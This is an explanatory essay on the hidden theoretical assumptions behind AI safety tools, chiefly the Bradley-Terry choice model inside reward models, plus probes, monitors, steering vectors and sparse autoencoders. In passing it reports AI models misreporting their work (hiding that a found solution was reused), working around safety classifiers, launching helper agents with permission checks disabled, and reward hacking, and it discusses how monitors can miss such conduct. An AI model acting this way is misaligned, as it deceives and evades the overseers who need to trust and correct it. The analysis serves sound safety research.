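# Tacit theoretical assumptions built into applied AI safety tools

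## Safety tools in use and the assumptions inside them

Applied AI safety tools are techniques that developers use to train, inspect and supervise AI systems so that the systems do less harm. Five of the best known are the reward model, the sparse autoencoder, the steering vector, the probe and the monitor. Each gives its users a simple output, such as a score or a verdict, which they use to decide whether to release a model, block a request or let a piece of software keep running. Whether they interpret that output correctly depends partly on theoretical assumptions. A reward model's score means what people take it to mean only if a certain account of human choice is roughly right, and a probe's score depends in the same way on an account of how neural networks store concepts. Much of this theory is older than the tools, and engineers mostly inherit it with the code and seldom have a reason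 to state it.

### Language models and RLHF

A language model is a neural network that predicts text. It splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that might come next. To write, it selects one of these tokens, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The network has a stack of layers between the input and the prediction, and each layer computes a long list of numbers, called an activation, for each token in the text. Activations encode what the network has computed about the text so far, in a format that nobody designed.

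A language model trained only on web text continues whatever text it is given. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) gives one such model the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model answers George W. Bush, then continues with fragments about gambling law and plant breeders' rights. A model with further training answers in two sentences and stops. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is an established part of that further training. Its classic form dates from InstructGPT, which OpenAI built in 2022.

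The recipe has three steps. Developers first train the model on about ten thousand examples of questions with good answers, so that it learns to answer at all. They then show people two responses to the same prompt, ask which they prefer, and use these choices to train a second network, the reward model, which gives any response a single score. This training uses the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that ties the chance of preferring one response to the gap between the two scores. In the last step, the language model writes many responses, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. InstructGPT used about 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for the last step.

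The method is attractive because people often can't write down what makes an answer good, and here they only have to choose between answers. The drawback is that the language model learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, and Lambert describes that score as at best a proxy for the real objective.

### Four tools for inspection and control

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network meant to make a model's activations readable. It rebuilds each activation by adding together a few entries from a large dictionary learned from many examples. Researchers name an entry after looking at the texts that switch it on. In spring 2026 Anthropic trained a sparse autoencoder on a layer about two thirds of the way through its model Claude Mythos Preview. *White-Box Interpretability*, a page of outside notes on that work, lists entries with names such as "security bypass" and "guilt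 and shame over moral wrongdoing". According to a companion page, *Section 4b*, an automated pipeline used entries for deception, distress and reward hacking (scoring well by exploiting a flaw in the task) to check transcripts from the model's training.

A steering vector changes a model's activations rather than describing them. Researchers typically show the model contrasting texts, some with a trait and some without, and use the difference between the resulting activations as the trait's direction. Adding that direction while the model runs should strengthen the trait, and subtracting it should weaken it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 reports that steering the model against its internal representation of being graded changed how it communicated in coding tasks. In separate experiments, researchers steered the model's recognition of tests, and Anthropic cited the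 results as one reason for thinking it unlikely that such recognition had seriously distorted the safety assessment.

A probe is a small classifier that takes activations as input and returns a score for one property of the text. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each number in the activation by a learned weight and adds up the results, which measures how far the activation lies along one direction. Claude Fable 5, the general-use version of Mythos 5, uses a probe to screen all traffic for signs of cyberattack. Suspicious conversations go to a separate language model, and the two results together determine whether to block.

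That separate language model is a simple monitor, which is a model that reads another model's outputs or actions and flags the bad ones. Monitors can also watch for misbehaviour that no user asked for. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra describes a monitor that covers every external use in which the model operates tools. The company says this takes a significant amount of computing.

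### What makes an assumption tacit

A tacit assumption is a claim that must be true for a tool's output to mean what users think it means, but that the tool does not test when it runs. For example, a reward model returns a score whether or not the people who supplied its training data made their choices in the way the training formula requires. A spreadsheet that rejects letters in a column of numbers also depends on an assumption about its input, but that assumption is not tacit because the spreadsheet checks it every time.

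A tacit theoretical assumption is a narrower idea than a failure mode, which *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2026) defines as a condition in which a safety technique has a non-negligible chance of failing. The paper's list of failure modes includes developers' unwillingness to pay for safety, which could make any tool fail but does not affect what the tool's output means.

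A stated limitation differs because readers see it with the result and can discount the result accordingly. For example, Anthropic also uses a natural language autoencoder, which translates an activation into a short English description, and warns beside its findings that these descriptions can be hallucinations and are not reliable readouts of a model's thoughts. The same assumption may be explicit in one place and tacit in another. Dung and Mai state two strong assumptions of RLHF, that raters recognise good performance and that reward models faithfully represent the raters' preferences, but neither appears next to the score during a training run.

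An ordinary bug makes code do something its developers did not intend, and correcting the code removes the fault. For example, while training Mythos 5, Anthropic accidentally let the training signal depend on the model's written reasoning in a small fraction of episodes. A tacit assumption can be false even when the code does exactly what its developers intended.

| Tool | What it outputs | What users take the output to mean | What must be true for that reading to hold |
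|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | One score for a response | How good people would judge the response to be | One scale of value lies behind the raters' choices, the choices follow the assumed formula, and raters can see what makes a response good |
| Sparse autoencoder | A few active dictionary entries, each with a strength | The concepts the network is using at that token | Concepts are directions among activations, few are active at once, and the dictionary contains the network's own directions |
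| Steering vector | Altered activations, and so altered behaviour | The same model with more or less of one trait | The trait lies along a straight line, a push along it has the same effect in every context, and the push disturbs little else |
| Probe | A score for one property | The network represents that property in this text | The direction that separated the training examples follows the property itself, in live traffic as well as in training |
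| Monitor | A verdict or a suspicion score | Work without a flag is probably safe | The monitor does not share the other model's blind spots, judges impartially, and reads an honest record |

Nothing in the last column is a fact about software, so no amount of checking the code will confirm it.

A tool built on a false assumption can still be useful. Sailors navigated for centuries by treating the stars as points on a sphere around the Earth. Something similar may have happened with one of the probes that Anthropic ran on Mythos 5. The probe, which was meant to detect boredom, flagged a transcript in which the model, working on a coding task, had found the finished solution in the project's history, used it, and not mentioned this in its final report. The flag was useful for a reviewer looking for dubious transcripts, though it is hard to believe that the probe was measuring boredom.

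The opposite case, in which a tool passes its tests but its output does not mean what people think, is more worrying. Fable 5's safeguards against cyberattack flagged 407 of 410 episodes in the ExploitBench benchmark. Every episode was an attempt to exploit a software flaw, so a detector that merely responded to talk of security flaws might have scored about as well. (The safeguards took 27 turns on average to react, which is some evidence that they are not that crude.) Telling the two apart requires a comparison with harmless security work, where the safeguards' record is weaker. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the successor model, Fable 5.1, reports fewer false alarms than Fable 5 had at launch but states that the classifiers will still block some benign uses. This may be sensible caution, but it also makes a flag weaker evidence of an attack than the benchmark figure suggests.

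### Three terms from theory

Upstream theory is general theory of choice, representation, reliability or optimisation that people developed independently of any particular tool. For example, a planner who forecasts how many commuters will use a new railway relies on a general theory of choice that economists developed.

Misspecification is a mismatch between the model a method assumes and the process that produced its data. For example, someone who fits a straight line to a child's height between the ages of two and ten will greatly overestimate that child's height at thirty.

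Identifiability is whether unlimited data of a given kind would determine a single answer. If a shopper always buys one loaf and one pint of milk, and the receipts show only the total, no number of receipts will reveal the price of the bread.

The last two examples differ in whether more data would help. Measuring the child for another ten years would show that the straight line is wrong, but another ten years of receipts would not help the shopper. A developer who responds to every doubt about a tool by collecting more of the same data is assuming that such data can reveal the problem.

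### Which tools are in production

As of late 2026, reward models, probes and monitors play a part in products the public uses. Sparse autoencoders and steering vectors are used mainly for research and for developers' own audits.

The evidence on reward models is broad but somewhat indirect, because leading companies publish little about how they train. Dung and Mai call RLHF a default ingredient in many training pipelines. In September 2026 Anthropic was still engaging crowd workers for "preference selection", which shows that it collects comparisons but not how it uses them. RLHF makes up a smaller share of training than it once did. Lambert describes the rise of training on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics, which doesn't require anyone's preferences. Even so, the published recipe for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, ends with a stage that mixes such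 problems with reward models for general preferences. Other developers use direct preference optimisation, which trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. It solves the same optimisation problem as RLHF, so these developers still rely on the reward model's theory of choice.

Developers use probes largely because they require little extra computation. Researchers at Anthropic found that a linear probe could match a separate classifier 2% of the size of the main model with almost no added computation, because the main model computes the activations anyway. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a two-stage system that starts with a linear probe and was tested in shadow deployment, meaning that it ran on real traffic without affecting users. Fable 5's cyber safeguards follow the same general design. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár,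 Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google has deployed probes in user-facing versions of Gemini. Anthropic also ran probes on every transcript during most of Mythos 5's later training, using them to find problems but never as a direct training signal.

Developers now also monitor their own staff's use of the models. OpenAI monitors the full record of what Astra does inside the company, including its written reasoning. Anthropic's internal monitoring caught Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers and, very rarely, launching helper agents with their permission checks switched off. Such cases made up less than 0.01% of monitored completions. Because this figure counts only what the monitor caught, it is a good estimate of how often the model misbehaved only if the monitor misses little, which is the assumption in the last row of the table.

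In published uses of sparse autoencoders, developers apply them to models they are releasing, as with Mythos Preview. For its investigations of Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic turned to a rival tool, the natural language autoencoder, which outputs a phrase rather than a list of dictionary entries.

Steering vectors once came close to being used on ordinary users' requests. When Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, it planned to secretly hamper requests for help with building rival frontier models. The original wording, which survives in a repost of the *System Card*, lists steering vectors as one possible method, along with altered prompts and light retraining, and estimates that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic. The commentary *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 The System Card* reports that Anthropic changed course within 48 hours after a massive negative reaction. It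 now openly sends such requests to a weaker model or blocks them. Anthropic also says that early prototypes of the abandoned safeguard caused repeated reasoning failures in the model, but because the safeguard could use several methods, it is unclear whether steering was the cause.

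## The model of human choice inside a reward model

The formula that turns people's choices into a reward model's scores is about a century old and comes from psychology and chess. In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone tried to explain why people who judge which of two stimuli is stronger don't always give the same answer. He proposed that the sensation each stimulus produces varies between occasions along a Gaussian curve, and that people report whichever sensation is stronger at the time. In 1929 the mathematician Ernst Zermelo published a method for rating chess players in which a player's chance of winning a game is their own strength divided by the sum of both players' strengths. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered this rule in 1952, and it is now named after them.

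In 1959 Duncan Luce derived the rule from the principle that the relative chances of choosing two options do not depend on what else is on offer. If diners order soup twice as often as salad, adding a pie to the menu should leave that ratio at two to one. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) collects more than twenty ways of arriving at the same rule and lists uses ranging from wine tasting to university rankings.

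The rule reached AI through the 2017 paper that launched modern RLHF, in which Christiano and colleagues borrowed it from Luce's work. In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) point out that neither this paper nor the InstructGPT paper explained what must be true of human raters for the rule to apply to them.

### From scores and noise to a training loss

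Suppose response A has a true score a and response B has a true score b. A rater perceives each score with some random error and picks the response that seems better. The rater therefore picks A whenever the error on B minus the error on A is less than a − b.

Turning this into a probability requires a distribution for the errors. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, use independent errors from the standard Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve that also describes extremes such as a year's highest flood. The chance that a Gumbel error falls below t is exp(−e^(−t)). If the error on A is t, then A wins when the error on B falls below t + (a − b), which has probability exp(−e^(−t − (a − b))). Averaging over all values of t (the substitution u = e^(−t) makes the integral easy) gives the Bradley-Terry model:

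P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b)))

The right-hand side is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that converts any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of one point gives 73.1%, and a gap of two gives 88.1%. If each player's strength is written as e raised to the score, the formula becomes Zermelo's chess rule.

Gaussian errors would give Thurstone's model instead. The exact shape of the noise seems to matter little and is probably the least worrying part of the theory. Hamilton and colleagues report that the two models usually fit data almost equally well, and *Parameter Estimation for Thurstone Choice Models* (2017) cites earlier work that found the same.

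In practice nobody knows the true scores, so developers work backwards from the choices. They take a language model, add a small layer that outputs one number, and use it to score both responses in each comparison. They then adjust the network to reduce the average of this loss:

loss = −log [ 1 / (1 + e^(−(score of chosen − score of rejected))) ]

The loss is 0.69 if the two scores are equal, 0.31 if the chosen response leads by one point, and 1.31 if it trails by one. It depends only on the gap between the scores, so, as Lambert notes, adding the same constant to every score doesn't change it. If raters compare only answers to the same prompt, the constant can differ from prompt to prompt. A score of 5 for a poem and 3 for a proof is then no evidence that the poem was better. Developers also usually discard data on how strongly a rater preferred the chosen response. Meta used this data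 in training Llama 2 but dropped it for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing gains.

### The same theory without a reward model

The loss in direct preference optimisation (DPO) also comes from the Bradley-Terry formula. The derivation starts from the last step of RLHF, in which developers maximise the average reward minus a penalty, scaled by a number β, for drifting from the original model. The optimal solution multiplies each response's original probability by e^(reward/β), then rescales the results to add up to one.

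DPO reverses this relation. If the trained model is the best solution for some reward, then that reward must equal β × log(new probability / original probability), plus a term that is the same for every response to the prompt. The shared term is hard to calculate, but it cancels because the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two responses' rewards. Developers can therefore replace the reward model's score in the loss with β × log(new probability / original probability).

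For example, suppose β is 0.1 and training has made the chosen answer eight times as likely as before and the rejected answer half as likely. The implied gap in reward is 0.1 × log 16, or 0.28, which corresponds to a prediction that raters prefer the chosen answer 56.9% of the time. (Because only the gap counts, training can widen it while making both answers less likely.)

*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) describes standard RLHF as making two approximations. It converts comparisons into individual scores, and it relies on a network to score responses unlike those in its training data. DPO avoids the second but keeps the first. Some related methods go further. Kahneman-Tversky optimisation, for instance, replaces the Bradley-Terry formula with one based on a psychological theory of gains and losses, and needs only a label of good or bad for each response.

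### What the formula assumes

Reading a Bradley-Terry score as a measure of quality requires six assumptions:

1. There is one scale of value. Each response to a prompt has a single true score that is the same for all raters. If one rater likes short answers and another likes thorough ones, the theory treats their disagreement as error about a shared quantity.
2. Only differences in score matter. A gap of one point gives 73.1% whether both responses are excellent or both are dreadful.
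3. Errors are independent. Suppose two essays are identical except that one has a misspelt title. Any misjudgement of the essay affects both copies equally, so almost everyone picks the clean copy, and the formula interprets this near-unanimity as a huge difference in value.
4. There is one level of noise. A careful expert and a tired beginner are equally erratic, on easy prompts and hard ones alike.
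5. Preferences are transitive. If A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A usually beats C, by a margin that the other two margins determine.
6. Raters see what matters. If raters reward a confident tone because they cannot check the facts, the formula may fit their choices perfectly, but the score will measure confidence.

Economists call a person rational if their preferences meet two conditions, which Zeng and colleagues set out. The preferences must be complete, meaning that the person can rank any two options, and transitive, meaning that if they prefer A to B and B to C, they also prefer A to C. Over a finite set of options, such a person behaves as if maximising a single number. Rationality in this sense doesn't require the person to be wise, selfish or well informed, and a rational person could always prefer a flattering falsehood to an unwelcome truth.

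Real people sometimes choose differently when they face the same options twice, so reward modelling relies on a looser assumption called Boltzmann rationality. It allows mistakes but assumes that the odds of choosing the better option grow exponentially with the difference in value. The odds are 2.7 to 1 for a gap of one point, 7.4 to 1 for two and 20 to 1 for three. Sun and colleagues derive the same formula from raters who are each perfectly consistent but have different biases. If raters choose A over B 73.1% of the time, every rater may therefore be somewhat unsure, or 73.1% of raters may firmly prefer A. Researchers cannot tell which is true from a dataset in which each pair appears only once.

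### When no scores fit

Suppose that A beats B 73.1% of the time and B beats C 73.1% of the time. Each rate implies a score gap of one point, so A must lead C by two points and beat it 88.1% of the time. But suppose people prefer A to C only 70% of the time, perhaps because comparing A with C draws attention to some quality that the other comparisons do not. This is hardly strange, since most people still prefer A to B, B to C and A to C. But 70% implies a gap of 0.85 points, and no three scores can make A lead C by both 0.85 and 2 points.

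Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that the data fit the Bradley-Terry model, and so scores exist, if and only if every response can be given a positive number that meets one condition. For any two responses to the same prompt, the number of times the first beat the second, divided by the number of times it lost, must equal the first response's number divided by the second's. The example fails this condition because A's number would have to be 7.4 times C's to match the first two rates and 2.3 times C's to match the third.

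Pukdee and colleagues also prove that the condition holds whenever the chosen and rejected responses are statistically independent given the prompt. A developer can arrange this by having a strong model write all the chosen responses and a weak model separately write all the rejected ones. The resulting score measures how much more likely the strong model is than the weak one to write a given response. No human judgement enters this procedure, so a perfect fit to the formula is poor evidence that the scores measure what people value. They warn that the choice model may be wrong for data in which someone produced the chosen response by editing the rejected one, since the two are then closely related.

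Even if no scores fit the preferences, training still produces scores. Pukdee and colleagues prove that, with enough data and a flexible enough network, training finds the Bradley-Terry model closest to the real preferences. Closeness here means Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one set of probabilities approximates another, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. In the example, this gives the following rates.

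| Pair | Measured | Closest fit if all pairs are equally common | Closest fit if A–C is ten times as common as each other pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| A beats B | 73.1% | 65.2% | 61.1% |
| B beats C | 73.1% | 65.2% | 61.1% |
| A beats C | 70.0% | 77.9% | 71.2% |

With equal numbers of comparisons, every prediction is wrong by about eight percentage points. The last column uses the same human preferences, but the scores change because the developer collected a different mix of pairs. If the developer never asked anyone to compare A with C, the model would fit the remaining data perfectly and predict 88.1% for the missing pair.

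More data of the same kind does not remove this error. In a simulation with 16 items, Pukdee and colleagues trained networks on preferences that followed the formula and on preferences altered to violate it. As they increased the number of comparisons from 128 to 131,072, the average error in the predicted rates fell from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points in the first case, but only from 10.2 to 6.6 in the second. The learned scores approached the same target in both cases.

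A high training loss might mean that the formula is wrong or just that the raters found the choices difficult. Part of the loss comes from the unpredictability of people's choices, which no model could remove, and developers rarely know how large that part is. Repeated comparisons of the same responses would help to separate the two explanations, but reward-modelling datasets seldom contain them. Sun and colleagues contrast these datasets with a public ranking of chatbots in which 130 models took part in an average of more than 26,000 comparisons each. In reward modelling, a typical response appears in only one comparison, so the network has to predict scores from the text. InstructGPT's raters ranked between four and nine responses at a time, which produces many overlapping pairs. But a ranking is transitive by construction, so it can't show whether a rater would have judged the pairs consistently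 if they had seen them separately.

### Getting only the order right

Sun and colleagues justify reward models without assuming that the logistic formula is true. If a developer generates several responses and keeps the one with the highest score, rescaling the scores does not change the choice as long as their order stays the same. For this purpose, a reward model only needs to rank any two responses as their true scores would, a property Sun and colleagues call order consistency. They replace the logistic formula with the weaker assumption that raters are more often right when the difference in quality is larger.

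This suggests a simpler method. A developer can label each response as having won or lost, train an ordinary classifier to predict the label, and use the classifier's output as the score, without modelling comparisons. Sun and colleagues compared this method with Bradley-Terry training in more than 12,000 experimental setups, covering six language models, two datasets, and various amounts and qualities of data. They tested each reward model by using it to pick the best of 500 responses. The classifiers generally performed better and were less affected by mistaken labels, but the Bradley-Terry models performed better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong.

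These results are good evidence that the exact loss is not essential, but weaker evidence that the underlying theory of choice is harmless. Hiring people for so many experiments would have been very expensive, so Sun and colleagues used an existing reward model as the rater and added errors with the logistic function. Every simulated rater therefore had a single scale of value and chose according to the Bradley-Terry formula. The experiments varied how noisy the raters were, but did not include raters whose choices no set of scores could fit.

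The mathematical guarantee has a similar limit. It applies only if the reward model disagrees with fewer than 15% of the raters' labels. Sun and colleagues consider error rates of 5% to 38% realistic for people, and at the upper end of that range, even a perfect reward model would disagree with too many new labels for the guarantee to apply.

Order is also not enough for every use of a reward model. In RLHF with a drift penalty, the best solution multiplies each response's probability by e^(reward/β), so the size of the gap matters. With β equal to 1, a one-point lead multiplies the odds in favour of the better response by 2.7, and a ten-point lead multiplies them by about 22,000, although the order is the same. And the argument presupposes that a correct order exists. If most raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, there isn't one. (When all pairs are equally common, Bradley-Terry training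 ranks responses by their average rate of winning, a voting rule known as the Borda count.)

### Rubrics and written verdicts

Two newer kinds of reward model are meant to improve on a single unexplained score. A generative reward model is a language model that reads one or more responses and writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. The other kind uses a rubric, a list of criteria such as "mentions the main side effects", which a judge, usually another language model, applies one by one. In *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) survey the rapid growth of rubrics and argue that conventional reward models reduce many aspects of quality to a coarse signal that gives little insight into why a response succeeded or failed.

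Judging by what developers publish, research seems to have moved faster than practice. In September 2026 Lambert still wrote that most preference training uses Bradley-Terry models, and that generative reward models tend to trail conventional ones on benchmarks, though the difference may be small. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) compares two 27-billion-parameter reward models from the Chinese company DeepSeek on four benchmarks. The generative model averages 69.9 and the Bradley-Terry model 68.6. Excluding the one benchmark whose questions are known to have leaked into training data, the averages are 64.5 and 64.3.

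Most rubric methods drop the logistic formula but keep the single scale, because the learning algorithm still needs one number for each response. *APTER* (2026) has a judge score each response on each criterion, then combines the scores into one reward. In *MatrixReward* (2026), a judge compares every pair of responses on every criterion. The method records each response's average win rate on each criterion, weights the criteria, and rewards responses for being close to the best observed profile and far from the worst. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) infers one underlying quality for each response from the criteria it meets, much as examiners infer a pupil's ability from questions of varying difficulty. On two small models, this came within 0.2 points of standard rubric training.

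Any method of scoring responses has to set how much strength in one quality makes up for weakness in another, such as how much clarity compensates for a factual error. In a Bradley-Terry model, this trade-off is hidden in the network's weights. In a rubric, it is often written down, so critics can object to it, though the assumption behind it may still be wrong.

A generative model that compares two responses directly relies less on the theory. It doesn't have to score the responses, so its design allows it to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. The model in *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* keeps the scores but gives each response a probability distribution over them. This lets it represent raters who are split between loving and hating an answer, though its final output is still one number per response. The Bradley-Terry model is the special case in which every distribution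 has the same Gumbel shape.

All of these methods still assume that somebody sees what matters. Several learn from the same human comparisons as a conventional reward model. *CDRRM* (2026) criticises Bradley-Terry training as opaque and prone to reward hacking, but derives its own rubrics by contrasting chosen and rejected responses. *RUBRIC-ARROW* (2026) also starts from pairwise preferences, although its trained model can judge a single response. In *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), one model writes a rubric, another uses it to choose between two responses, and training rewards both models when the choice matches the recorded human preference. If the rater missed a factual error and chose the more fluent answer, this training rewards a rubric that also misses the error.

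## What reward learning computes when raters disagree

Standard RLHF, as Zeng and colleagues describe it, fits a single reward to the comparisons of everyone who supplied data. If those people want different things, training has to combine their preferences, and developers seldom choose the method deliberately. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that the learned reward scores follow the Borda count, the voting rule based on average win rates.

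The result covers more than disagreement between people. Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term hidden context for anything that influences a choice but is missing from the reward model's input. Examples include the rater's identity, the day of the week and the instructions the rater was following.

### Why the scores follow a voting rule

Suppose a developer has a fixed set of responses to one prompt, compares every pair equally often, collects unlimited data and lets the network give each response any score. Training stops improving the Bradley-Terry loss when no small change to any score would lower it. Setting the derivative to zero shows that, for every response A, the wins that the scores predict must then add up to the wins that raters actually gave it:

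sum over all C of logistic(score of A − score of C) = sum over all C of (share of raters who prefer A to C)

Both sums include a comparison of A with itself, counted as half a win. The left-hand side is the same increasing function of the response's score for every response, so a response with more wins must have a higher score. Dividing the right-hand side by the number of responses gives the Borda count. Developers often add a small penalty on large scores, which adds another increasing term to the left-hand side, so responses with more wins still have higher scores.

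The proof needs equal sampling because otherwise the left-hand side differs from one response to the next. If the developer compares A mostly with weak responses and B mostly with strong ones, their totals are not comparable. A version of the theorem still holds if the developer draws both responses in each pair independently from a list in which some responses appear more often than others. Wins against common responses then count for more. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) uses this version and finds no obvious way to extend it to pairs whose two responses were not drawn independently of each other.

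Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example in which the Borda count produces an odd result. Response A has a utility of 10 for 60% of raters and 0 for the rest. B has a utility of 3 for 90% of raters and 1 for the rest, and C has a utility of 2 for everyone.

| Response | Average value | Wins against the other two | Average rate of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6.0 | 60% against B, 60% against C | 60% |
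| B | 2.8 | 40% against A, 90% against C | 65% |
| C | 2.0 | 40% against A, 10% against B | 25% |

A is worth most on average, and a majority prefers it to either alternative, but B gets the highest reward because it beats C so often. If the developer removed C from the data, A would get the highest reward. The order of two responses can therefore depend on a third, which Luce's principle rules out for a single chooser. In voting theory, the result violates two axioms: that an option which beats every other by a majority should win, and that irrelevant alternatives should not affect the ranking.

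*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) cites a proof that RLHF respects majorities if only one rater labels each pair. A response that wins all its comparisons then has the highest possible average. Reward-modelling datasets often have one label per pair, but the majority preference for each pair is then just one rater's preference. A network also tends to give similar texts similar scores, so it probably still averages over raters to some extent.

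The Borda count also gives raters a reason to lie. In the example, A's supporters all rank B second and C last. Suppose a fifth of them, or 12% of all raters, falsely report that they prefer C to B. B's win rate against C then falls from 90% to 78%, its average win rate falls to 59%, and A gets the highest reward. These raters improve A's position without misreporting any comparison that involves A.

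To do this deliberately, they would need a rough idea of how other people were voting. A paid rater has little reason to find out, but an organised group of users giving feedback on a public chatbot might. Replacing the Borda count would not remove the problem entirely. In the 1970s Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved that every deterministic voting rule with at least three possible winners sometimes rewards dishonest votes, unless one voter decides everything.

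### When a minority cares more

Comparisons record which response a person prefers but not directly how strongly they prefer it. Suppose 80% of users prefer A by 0.1 units of utility, a measure of how much a response is worth to someone, and 20% prefer B by 1.0. If one person's units are comparable with another's, giving everyone A produces an average benefit of 0.08, and giving everyone B produces 0.2. If users always pick their favourite, A wins 80% of comparisons, so its reward exceeds B's by log(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39.

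Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a hypothetical chatbot for college applicants with the same problem. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American grant for low-income students. RLHF therefore teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less, which slightly helps most users and badly hurts those who need the money.

Users who sometimes make mistakes reveal more about their preferences than users who never do. Suppose each user follows their own Bradley-Terry rule, so that the chance of choosing A over B is the logistic function of k times A's utility minus B's utility, where the subtraction is done first. k, often called the noise parameter or temperature, is higher for more decisive users.

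| k | How often A wins | A's lead in reward | Response with the higher reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.4% | −0.10 | B |
| 5 | 49.9% | 0.00 | Nearly tied |
| 10 | 58.5% | 0.34 | A |
| Users always pick their favourite | 80.0% | 1.39 | A |

More decisive raters make the result worse. When k is 1, the logistic curve is almost straight over the relevant range, so a preference ten times as strong moves the win rate nearly ten times as far from 50%. When k is 10, the minority chooses B almost every time and cannot express its preference any more strongly, while the majority, despite its slight preference, chooses its favored option 73% of the time. A developer who screens raters for consistency might therefore lose the information that protects the minority.

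Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that average utility is not identifiable from pooled comparisons, meaning that no method can always recover it, even with unlimited data. For example, suppose half of the users in one population prefer B by 3 and half prefer A by 1, while in another population half prefer B by 1 and half prefer A by 3. If people always pick their favourite, both populations split evenly, although B is better on average in the first and A is better on average in the second.

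Some disagreement is harmless. If departures from each response's average utility are independent and have the same distribution across responses, then under mild conditions reward learning ranks responses by average utility. That assumption might hold for raters whose attention wanders at random, but it doesn't hold in the Pell Grant case, where users disagree far more about one kind of answer than about others.

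### Bounds on the loss

Gölz and colleagues measure how bad these errors can become using distortion, which is the best average utility a model could achieve divided by the average utility it does achieve, in the worst case over all populations. A method with a distortion of 2 always achieves at least half of the best possible average utility. They assume that utilities lie between 0 and 1, that data is unlimited, and that each user follows a Bradley-Terry rule with the same k.

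Their bounds depend on how far the logistic curve is from a straight line. Its steepest slope, divided by its average slope between a utility difference of 0 and a difference of 1, is

D = (k/2) × (1 + e^(−k)) / (1 − e^(−k))

D is the factor by which a tiny preference can count for more, per unit of utility, than the strongest possible one. If each user supplies only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below D. The example with the 80% majority comes close to this limit. When k is 5, D is about 2.5, and the comparisons split almost evenly even though B is worth 2.5 times as much as A on average. With many responses like A and only one like B, the comparisons would barely distinguish B from the rest.

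Nash learning from human feedback, proposed by Munos and colleagues, reaches this limit. Instead of scoring responses, it looks for a policy (a probability for each possible response) that wins at least half of its comparisons on average against every other policy. This policy is a Nash equilibrium of a game in which two copies of the model compete for a rater's vote. Its distortion is D, because a policy that wins at least half the time against the best policy must have at least 1/D of the best policy's average utility. The same reasoning applies when both copies must stay close to the starting model, so that constraint doesn't weaken the guarantee.

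For RLHF without such a limit, the proof has to compare both the best response and the Borda winner with the average response. Each comparison introduces a factor of D, so the upper bound is D squared.

| k | How often a user picks a worthless response over a perfect one | Distortion of Nash learning | Upper bound for RLHF without a drift limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| 4.6 | 1% | 2.3 | 5.5 |
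| 10 | 0.005% | 5.0 | 25 |

RLHF's true worst case lies between the last two columns, and for very decisive users it is at least about twice that of Nash learning. In this analysis, DPO has the same distortion as RLHF, and so do public chatbot rankings that fit a Bradley-Terry model to votes from people with very different tasks.

A drift limit can make RLHF much worse. Suppose k is 4.6. For 96% of users, C is worth 1, A is worth 0.22 and B is worth nothing. For the other 4%, B is worth 1 and the others are worth nothing. A beats B in 70% of comparisons and is worth about five times as much on average. But B beats C in 4.9% of comparisons, while A beats C in only 4.6%, because the 4% of users who value B strongly prefer it to C. If C is 200 times as common in the comparison data as A or B, the comparisons with C determine the rewards, and B gets a higher reward than A.

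This matters only if the model can't learn to write C, which is the best response and has the highest reward. If the starting model hardly ever writes C and the drift limit keeps it that way, RLHF trains the model to write B rather than A.

Gölz and colleagues prove that losses of this kind can grow exponentially with k. If developers choose the members of a pair together rather than independently, RLHF's distortion has no upper bound. The exponential example, however, requires C to be about e^k times as common as the others, or to have a great many near-copies. Developers often collect the compared responses from the starting model itself, which would rule out the mismatch in the example, so the distortion in practice may be much smaller than the bound. Gölz and colleagues leave open how large it is in that case.

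### Three consistent raters can produce a cycle

Pooling can also produce preferences that no set of scores fits. Suppose three raters rank responses A, B and C from best to worst as ABC, BCA and CAB. Each rater is consistent, but two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The Marquis de Condorcet published this paradox in 1785.

A win rate of two thirds requires a score gap of log 2, or 0.69. The three gaps around the cycle would therefore have to add up to 2.08, but the gaps around any cycle of three scores add up to zero. Since every response wins half of its comparisons, Bradley-Terry training gives all three the same score. The trained model then predicts an even split on every pair, and its training loss is the same as if the raters had flipped coins.

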